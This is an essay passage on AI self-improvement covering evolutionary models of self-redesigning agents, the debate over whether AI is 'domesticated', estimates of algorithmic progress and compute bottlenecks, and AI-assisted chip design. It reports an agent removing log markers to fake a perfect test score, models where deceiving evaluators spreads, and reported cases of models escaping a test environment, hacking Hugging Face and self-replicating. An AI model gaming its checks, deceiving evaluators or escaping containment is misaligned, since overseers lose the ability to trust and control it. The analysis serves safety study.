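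In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each agent first generates *n* variants of itself. Each variant closes a random share of the distance, between 0 and ρ, where ρ is 1 on the easiest problems and lower on harder ones. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. Generating and selecting variants adds 2*G* to the Lamarckian rate, where *G* measures the average gain from the best variant. When ρ is 1, *G* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, or 2.93 for ten variants. When ρ is lower, *G* stays below −log(1 − ρ) for any *n*.

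| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Regret left after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.39 | 68% |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.71 | 49% |
| Agent-directed, ρ = 0.5, any number of variants | Lamarckian rate + 2*G* | below 2.10 | more than 12% |
| Agent-directed, ρ = 1, ten variants | Lamarckian rate + 2*G* | 6.57 | about 0.1% |

Inherited learning has a higher long-run rate than natural selection only if λ is above 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.18 here. In other words, learning has to close the gap faster than selection would have removed the plants that lag behind.

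The long-run rates also leave out the time natural selection takes to get started. In Lo and Zhao's example, the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6, λ is 0.1, and one individual in 10,000 starts out adapted. The Lamarckian rate is only 30% higher than the Darwinian one, yet natural selection takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the regret, while inherited learning takes 22. Most of the difference is the time the rare lineage needs to become common. Agents that generate a single variant per generation, with ρ at 0.5, need about six generations. The comparison somewhat understates natural selection because the model leaves out mutation, so Darwinian evolution never finds the right behaviour if no individual starts with it.

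The returns from more search diminish quickly. In the plant example, going from ten variants to 10,000 (the number of agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem) raises the rate on the easiest problems from 6.57 to only about 20. With ρ at 0.5, ten variants already give a rate of 1.93, and the rate stays below 2.10 however many are tried. On hard problems, therefore, how far a single attempt can get matters more than how many attempts an AI can make.

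### What the rates leave out

All these rates are per generation, and a generation can take any amount of time. Suppose agents test their variants one after another, and each test takes as long as the learning step. A generation with ten variants then lasts eleven times as long as one with none, so its rate of 6.57 becomes 0.60 per unit of time, slower than the 0.71 from learning alone. One variant per generation would be fastest, at 1.36. Agents can avoid the delay by testing variants in parallel, but that takes more chips, and the model does not include hardware.

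Lo and Zhao calculate how many variants an agent should generate to adapt using as few resources as possible. When λ is 0.1 and each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of the learning step, the best number is nine if ρ is 1 and three if ρ is 0.2. If ρ is 0.005, the agent should not search at all. An AI with limited resources would therefore search least on the hardest problems, where people might most want its help.

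The model also favours the agents in other ways. All their variants move in the right direction, whereas many of a programmer's ideas make a program worse, and an outside evaluator always recognises the best variant. Search could be expected to help under these conditions, because the agents do everything that Lamarckian learners do and take an extra step towards the goal. The ceiling on hard problems and the minimum value of λ are more informative because they were harder to predict.

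Lo and Zhao also keep λ, ρ and the amount of search the same in every generation. The agents get better at their task but no better at improving themselves, so the model doesn't include the feedback that would make self-improvement recursive. It supports the claim that directed redesign can be much faster than natural selection, but we can't use it to determine whether the process would speed up over time.

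### Fast progress towards the wrong target

If the evaluator in the plant example wrongly rewards a mix of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the agents' scores improve exactly as fast as they would with a correct evaluator. But their true regret falls from 0.193 to 0.026 and then stays there, no matter how many variants they try.

The population can still recover, because natural selection depends on how many offspring the plants actually leave. The minority with the right mix slowly outgrows the misled agents. The population's regret falls at a rate of about 0.05 per generation, whereas the agents approached the wrong target at a rate of more than 0.71. Smaller errors do less harm but last longer. If the evaluator's target were 0.79, the correction rate would be only about 0.0006.

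AI could recover in this way only if someone kept running systems that had never trained on the faulty test, and if real-world results decided which systems spread. Neither condition is guaranteed. Lo and Zhao describe a faulty test from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its developers used markers in its logs to detect when the agent faked tool use. One of the agent's descendants got a perfect score by removing the markers.

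### Harris's tree of programs

Lo and Zhao assume that the agents know roughly which way to go, but Harris, at University College London, does not make that assumption. He starts from the fact that a DNA mutation is usually small and a later one can reverse it, whereas an AI might write a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. The AI's descendants are very unlikely ever to return to the original program.

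Harris therefore places all possible programs on an endless branching tree. Each program designs its successors, with a fixed probability for each design. People don't control these designs, but they decide how much computing the successors get, and this allocation is the program's fitness.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. Fisher's theorem rules out a fall in fitness only when there is no mutation, and here nearly every new program is a drastic mutation. The simplest counterexample is a tree with a single branch, where each program designs one successor slightly worse than itself. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can fall to zero. Selection alone therefore doesn't ensure improvement, though a capable AI may well design something better than itself.

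A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.2 and its descendants all have 1.0, while program B has a fitness of 0.9 and its descendants all have 1.1. After five generations, B has more descendants than A, and its lead keeps growing. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B. He proves that no descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor. A developer who keeps the model with the best test score may therefore discard the one that would have designed the best successors.

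Harris then shows that progress is guaranteed if fitness has an upper limit and the programs satisfy a condition called η-locking. Under this condition, every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only copy itself. The population's average fitness then converges to the highest level that any reachable program approaches. A weaker condition requires only that every program have at least a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. That sets a minimum for long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely.

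The locked copies work as a store of past successes. A very fit program may have very unfit offspring, but its locked copy keeps multiplying at the same rate and eventually crowds out everything less fit. An agent that returns to its old version whenever a new skill lowers its score uses a simple form of the same idea. The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can be so successful that it swamps all the stored copies, and most of its offspring may then be failures.

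The theorem gives no timescale. If a locked program begins as a thousandth of the population and is 1% fitter than the rest, it needs about 700 generations to make up half of it. The "highest reachable" level depends on what the programs happen to design, and it could be low.

### When deception pays

The locking condition is less reassuring if people can be fooled into rewarding deception. In another version of the model, Harris splits fitness into two parts, one from real ability and one from fooling the people who hand out the computing. The two parts are added together and evolve independently. Under the same conditions as before, both rise to their maximum. If ability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the population's fitness ends up close to 13, with nearly a quarter of it coming from deception.

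The result depends on assuming that deception never interferes with ability. If evaluators caught most deceivers and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgment, so that a program gains nothing by fooling people. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as the agent that removed its log markers did.

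A high average can also be little comfort, because a single badly designed program could cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others were close to the best. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs and any ability to adjust their designs to how people behave. An AI with that ability might learn to deceive much faster than it would through selection.

### Whether AI is a domesticated species

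In Lo and Zhao's main model, the evaluator knows the right answer, and in Harris's model, people decide which programs get computing power. Biologists and philosophers have been arguing about how much safety that kind of control provides.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AIs will evolve by natural selection and acquire the selfish drives of evolved animals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent agents with foresight direct it, the less it resembles the blind process that made animals selfish. They compare AI development to domestication. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they escape and regain their autonomy. Most house cats are only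 partly domesticated, since they roam freely. Breeders made dogs safe by not breeding those that attacked people.

Boudry emphasizes reproduction because he doubts the other main argument that AI could be dangerous. That argument, which Soares used, is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that it rests on contested assumptions, whereas natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. If he is right on both points, people can prevent the danger by keeping control of which AIs reproduce.

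In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They report that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, produced parasites and then parasites of those parasites, though nobody had selected for either.

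Both sides want to keep AI out of the second kind of scenario. They disagree about how safe the first kind is and how easily it could turn into the second.

Müller and colleagues object that breeders selected cows for milk and dogs for fur, which made the animals no harder to control, whereas developers select AI for its ability to think, and people control animals largely because people think better. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. That is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent may have a web browser and other people's passwords. A reader of Boudry's later essay pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's models, though developers had selected them, broke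 out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Another objection is that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and criminals all select for what they want. A developer may select for obedience, and a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred crops without central control, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will turn out the same. He says that AIs bred by criminals for attacks are dangerous, but that the harm still comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

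This supports the word "domesticated" better than the conclusion that AI will be safe. Cigarettes are a product of deliberate human selection, and they have killed a great many people. In Harris's model, the traits that spread are those that win computing resources, whether or not anyone intended them, so a platform that rewards manipulation will get more of it.

Boudry argues that language models that deceive are only continuing the kind of story they are given, much as they declare their love when placed in a romance. For deception to evolve, he says, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and developers retrain models that deceive. But developers can only retrain against deception they notice. If evaluators prefer systems that merely look more honest or more useful, deceptive systems can outcompete honest ones even under full human control. Calling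 the process breeding doesn't settle whether this happens, which depends on how good the tests are.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for the same journal, calling the claim that AI is close to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reply in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants the risk but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without understanding the genetics.

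Dog breeding is a poor guide to the risk from rare flaws in AI models, because a model can handle far more tasks than a dog can. Suppose a model fails disastrously on one task in a million. A developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about once a day. A dog with an equally rare flaw might never show it, and the dog can't be quickly copied a million times as a model can.

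Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They claim only that this could lead to the ecosystem scenario, not that it is evolution yet. Boudry thinks AI is still far from that point. Müller and colleagues' original paper had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching, and he objected that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had competed in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has only ever been subject to human selection.

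That comparison assumes blind selection. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", because AI need not wait for random mutations. An escaped AI that could redesign itself might adapt in far fewer generations than a virus. Boudry could still ask why an AI with no drive to survive would redesign itself. Soares's argument supplies a possible motive, since even an AI with an ordinary task might copy itself to finish it. People convinced by that argument have much more reason to worry about escaped AIs than people who expect the motive to come only from long natural selection.

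A lineage's starting point also affects how it evolves. Another of Boudry's readers noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because breeders shaped their ancestors. An escaped AI might likewise keep much of its training. But this is less reassuring if the AI can thoroughly rewrite its descendants in one generation than if they change by small random mutations.

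Boudry doesn't expect a disaster even if some AIs go feral. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to wipe them out would favour the ones hardest to catch, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting down the feral ones. He thinks an escaped AI could threaten humanity only if it improved fast enough to win before anyone could respond, which he finds implausible because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

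Parasites and hosts, though, both change at the speed of genetic evolution. If only one side could redesign itself, there would be little reason to expect the same balance. Obedient AIs could probably redesign themselves too, and they might have more computers to do it with. The outcome would depend on which side improved faster, and biology offers no measurement of that.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for the conditions of evolution directly instead of arguing about whether AI is still domesticated. They would have regulators examine whether a system:

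- creates copies of itself;
- passes on its memory, tools or code;
- varies what it passes on;
- faces pressures that favour some variants over others;
- can reach outside resources such as web browsers and cloud computers.

Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, and no agent could buy cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Several 2026 agents that keep their own notes already inherit and vary what they have learned, and the results are selected by test score. Whether people still control these agents' reproduction depends mostly on who can start new copies and who pays for the computers.

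## How fast AI software improves on a given stock of computers

Researchers have measured how fast people improve AI software, though biology offers no measurement of how fast an AI could redesign itself. By most estimates, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third or less each year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grows by only about 50%. Software has therefore outpaced chips, as claim (a) predicts. But developers were buying many more computers while software was improving, so these estimates don't show how fast it would improve if the supply of computers stopped growing.

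### How researchers measure software progress

If one developer trains a model with 90 units of compute, and a year later another trains an equally good model with 30, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The simplest way to estimate its growth is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute they needed fell. This can give absurd results when there are few models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would grow more than 200-million-fold in a year.

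A steadier method fits a line to many models at once:

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Better software raises *b*. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one measure of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts *k* at about 6.5 on this index, so tripling the compute adds about seven points. For example, if next year's models score seven points higher with the same compute, their software is about three times as efficient.

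Using statistical models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that software improved by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a factor of about 6 a year for more recent models. Ho, who led both studies, admits that the evidence is weak. One of the models assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false, and a critic calculated that correcting this might make growth up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess is nevertheless a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike the older estimates, which mostly leave it out, his guess includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

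MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it estimates that the compute needed to match what another developer had already achieved fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but someone had to train the teacher first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, which doesn't show that developers could reach new ones on the same computers.

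The cost of running models has fallen quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of the drop came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After adjusting for both, the gain from better software was about a factor of 3 a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

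### Software, chips and spending compared

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold in chips' computing per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending on chips, and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". In November 2026, Epoch AI gave newer figures for hardware in *Trends in AI* (2026) and for two laboratories' spending in *Data Insights*.

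| What grows | Yearly growth, Genewein and colleagues | Yearly growth, Epoch AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 1.49× |
| Spending on computing | 2.5× | 3× at OpenAI, 4× at Anthropic |
| Compute used for the largest training runs | 4× | 5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3×, possibly 6× | 10× (Ho's guess) |

The two laboratories are growing faster than the industry. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, spending on chips must be growing by a factor of only about 1.7 a year.

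If software efficiency tripled each year for a decade while chips improved 1.5-fold a year, software would multiply effective compute by about 59,000 and chips by about 58. Yet the gap between the annual rates is modest by biological standards. By Perreault's measure of proportional change, software improves 2.7 times as fast as chips if its efficiency triples each year, and 5.7 times as fast if it grows tenfold. Both ratios fall within the range he found between artefacts and animals, though he measured size rather than performance.

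The effects of better software and better hardware can be hard to separate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Faster memory and better software for serving models could both have contributed to the difference.

### Whether the gains depend on bigger computers

If AI software became ten times as efficient each year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. A gain that large is hard to reconcile with Ho's observation that the two models' designs aren't very different.

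Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the gains came from. Most earlier work had assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, but Gundlach and colleagues let the proportion vary with the size of the training run. If the old method needs compute *C*, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f* may grow with *C*.

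One group of researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed for training by less than half. Together with the earlier switch to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few further changes brought the total to about 76 times. A 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

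Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolated the trend to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain.
- "Chinchilla" scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, gave a 3.7-fold gain.
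- Everything else they counted gave a 2.6-fold gain.

Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With a much smaller budget of 10^16 calculations, software progress over the period comes to about 20-fold. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, implies about a 32-fold improvement in a decade. So for anyone with small computers, hardware may have outpaced software.

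Part of what looks like steady software progress comes from buying more computers. Developers switched from the LSTM to the Transformer once, but the Transformer's advantage then grew with every larger training run, without any further invention. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Their example is a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same further improvement, called mixture of experts. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their advantage stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero.

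Software could still improve on a fixed stock of computers. A developer with 2023's machines and 2012's methods could have made the whole 3,360-fold gain by finding the right ideas, without buying more chips. Today's laboratories already own enormous machines, so a new idea that works best at large scale would help them immediately. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion driven by software alone. Which argument is right depends on how many such ideas remain undiscovered and whether they keep working without more compute. In one extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute.

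The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the LSTM results were extrapolated across a roughly hundred-thousand-fold increase in compute. The 2024 study had found only negligible changes in how performance scales, though it relied on existing models rather than controlled experiments. Ho finds scale dependence plausible but thinks it can't explain everything, because AI abilities improved in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. He credits better training data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data or post-training. Gains from better data might well continue on a fixed stock of computers, although some of those computers would be needed to produce the data.

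### Why research needs computers

Finding ideas that save compute also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments.

Researchers have to run large experiments because many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Other ideas help only large models. Training a model to reason at length, for example, would probably have been wasted on one as small as GPT-2. A University of Chicago team's review of past advances, published by Epoch AI as *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable ideas may even make small models worse, so a laboratory without large computers would discard them.

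Now suppose that a laboratory gets a thousand AI researchers for every human one but no more chips for experiments. They could think harder about which experiments to run, and they could learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the question in a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

research effort = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

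*K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and γ is the weight given to compute. The most important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output however much the other grows. The table shows what happens if compute stays fixed and labour and compute start out equally important.

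| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what laboratories bought. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix, then

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) was 2.58, which implies that the two are strong substitutes.

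In a second version, they counted experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers must test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, progress depends on how many such tests they can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. As the best models grew, the cost of each test rose faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

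The first version has better data, but it ignores the growing size of useful experiments. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate, which should not have happened if this version were right. The second version is more realistic, but its numbers have a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much for research as for training in every year. As a result, the number of full-sized experiments, which is the quantity this version is about, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for research as for final training in 2024. An error in the ratio would do no harm if it were constant, but a gap that large makes it hard to trust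 that the ratio stayed the same.

Both versions also rely on staff counts that include people who do no research, and on guesses about wages and chips. Four firms' choices over a decade are also weak evidence of what a thousandfold increase in labour would do. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress, perhaps using AI labour to save money. Until someone does this, estimates of the strength of the compute bottleneck will rest largely on judgement. Ho expects it to be strong, but not strong enough to rule out an explosion.

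### Better scaffolding and better models

AI systems have already begun to improve AI software, often by changing the scaffolding (or harness), the ordinary program that runs around a model and controls what it reads, which tools it can use and when it tries again. Better scaffolding improves results with the same weights and chips, and a developer can test a change in minutes or hours. Improving the model itself means changing its weights, which usually requires a new training run. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly distinguish systems that adapt their harnesses from those that train on data they generate and those that carry out AI research.

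The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps an archive of coding agents and changes only the code around their shared language model, which stays frozen. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, has that agent edit its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. New agents that still work join the archive, so a mediocre agent can later have good descendants. Its developers reported that the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a test built from real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%.

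The design has a feedback loop because changes that make the agent better at programming can also make it better at changing itself, as the mathematician Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. He adds that such systems come nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, which is fair in this case because the underlying model learned nothing. Progress also slows or stops once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can detect. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to overcome this limit.

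AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the idea to an agent that does machine-learning research. The inner agent treats an engineering problem as a tree of candidate programs, runs them, and builds on the ones that score well. According to AI Engineer, an outer loop rewrites the inner agent and selects improved versions, with a fixed budget for evaluating them. After eight days, the system had beaten a harness that experts had tuned by hand for two years, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). That is about 90 times as fast in calendar time, but the comparison leaves out the hours the experts worked and the compute each side used. A week after the announcement in July 2026, AI Agent Store (2026) noted that Weco had not yet released the code and materials needed to reproduce the result.

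Other systems work on model training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run experiments on nanochat, a small language-model project, and Latent Space reports that the agent found about 20 changes whose benefits add up. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis (Yang, 2026), reports that AI can search a larger range of learning methods than researchers could explore by hand. These results are closer to the loop that Good described, because the improvements can go into the next model. But searching takes the least compute on small models, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most important ideas may not show their benefits at that scale.

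### How much AI speeds up AI research

The leading laboratories now use agents heavily in their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and Epoch AI found in October that such spending was doubling roughly every month.

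These figures measure what goes into research, and figures closer to its results are smaller or harder to interpret. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very demanding code changes on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

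Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from other sources. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and staff in a company survey estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such self-reports are suspect, because in a controlled trial METR ran in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down even though the programmers believed they had worked faster.

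Research can also speed up much less than coding does. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of the work, and that compute will matter more as other obstacles shrink. An episode in August showed on a small scale how scarce its compute is. Security rules restricted experiments on its newest class of model, Astra, and computing for those experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips so quickly that they made up about 85% of the drop.

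Cunningham and colleagues ask whether gains of this size are enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. If algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both been tripling each year, as they assume, continued acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the period in which its staff reported a fourfold gain, or 9% a point. The METR survey's figures, spread over the same 16 points, would give 2% to 4%.

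But their 15% threshold depends heavily on the rate of software progress. With their other numbers unchanged, it falls to about 9% if efficiency grows sixfold a year and to about 7% if efficiency grows tenfold, which is Ho's guess. Anthropic's self-reported gain would then be roughly at or above the threshold, while METR's would remain below it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

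## Whether AI can improve its chips faster than human engineers

Those thresholds apply to progress on a fixed stock of chips. An AI that could design better chips would have a second way to speed itself up, one that people never had with their brains. How much it would help depends on how well AI designs chips and how much of the time between an idea and a working chip is spent on design.

### From an idea to a data centre

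A large AI chip goes through the stages below. The times are rough, and the first four stages overlap.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Architects decide how much computing, memory and networking the chip needs | 3–6 months | Thinking |
| Logic design | Engineers write code that describes the circuits | 6–12 months | Thinking |
| Verification | Engineers check that the circuits do what they should | 9–18 months | Thinking and computing |
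| Layout | Engineers and software arrange the circuits on the silicon | 4–9 months | Thinking and computing |
| Manufacture | A factory builds the chips layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer | 3–5 months | Physical |
| Packaging and testing | Another plant cuts up the wafer and joins the chips to memory | 1–2 months | Physical |
| Trials | Engineers run the first chips and look for faults | 3–9 months | Both |
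| Installation | Data centres fit the chips into racks and connect power and cooling | 1–6 months | Physical |

Design ends with the tape-out, when the team sends the finished layout to the factory. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that designing the most advanced chips takes 18 to 36 months and costs $600 million or more, at least half of it for labour. Sequoia has invested in a company that promises faster design, so it has a reason to make current methods look slow. But a Chinese overview of the industry, Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), gives a similar 18 to 24 months. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that an advanced wafer then needs 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, and that packaging and testing take about six more.

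Suppose designing a chip takes 24 months and everything after that takes 12. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall from 36 months to a little over 14, which is two and a half times as fast. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, the chip would still take a year to arrive.

Verification is hard to speed up just by thinking faster, because it also depends on computing power. Engineers test a chip before it exists by simulating it, and an ordinary simulation of a large chip may run only 100 or so clock ticks per second, while the real chip runs about a billion. Simulating one second of the chip's work would therefore take nearly four months. Special machines called emulators cut this to about 17 minutes, but they are expensive and engineers have to share them. A thousand AI engineers would need many more computers to test their ideas on, just as a thousand AI researchers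 would. Mistakes also get through despite the testing. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, which sells verification software, only 14% of chip projects got by without a second version.

### The argument over AlphaChip

Layout is the stage where researchers have argued most about whether AI beats engineers. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* that Google later named AlphaChip. It treats part of the job, the placing of large blocks such as memories, as a game:

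1. A neural network puts the blocks on a grid, one at a time.
2. A conventional program fits the millions of small components in around them.
3. The network gets a score based on the length of the wiring and on how crowded the layout is.
4. It adjusts its weights and plays again. Practice on earlier chips helps it with new ones.

The AlphaChip paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, AlphaChip contributed to four generations of Google's TPU AI chips.

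Critics questioned whether the method was better than other software, but didn't dispute that it was faster than people. A group inside Google led by Satrajit Chatterjee wrote in 2022 that older methods did as well or better, and Google fired him that year. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt AlphaChip from Google's published code and the paper. Commercial software and simulated annealing generally beat the rebuilt version. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, tries random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, added that the *Nature* paper's comparison with engineers left out too much for outsiders to check.

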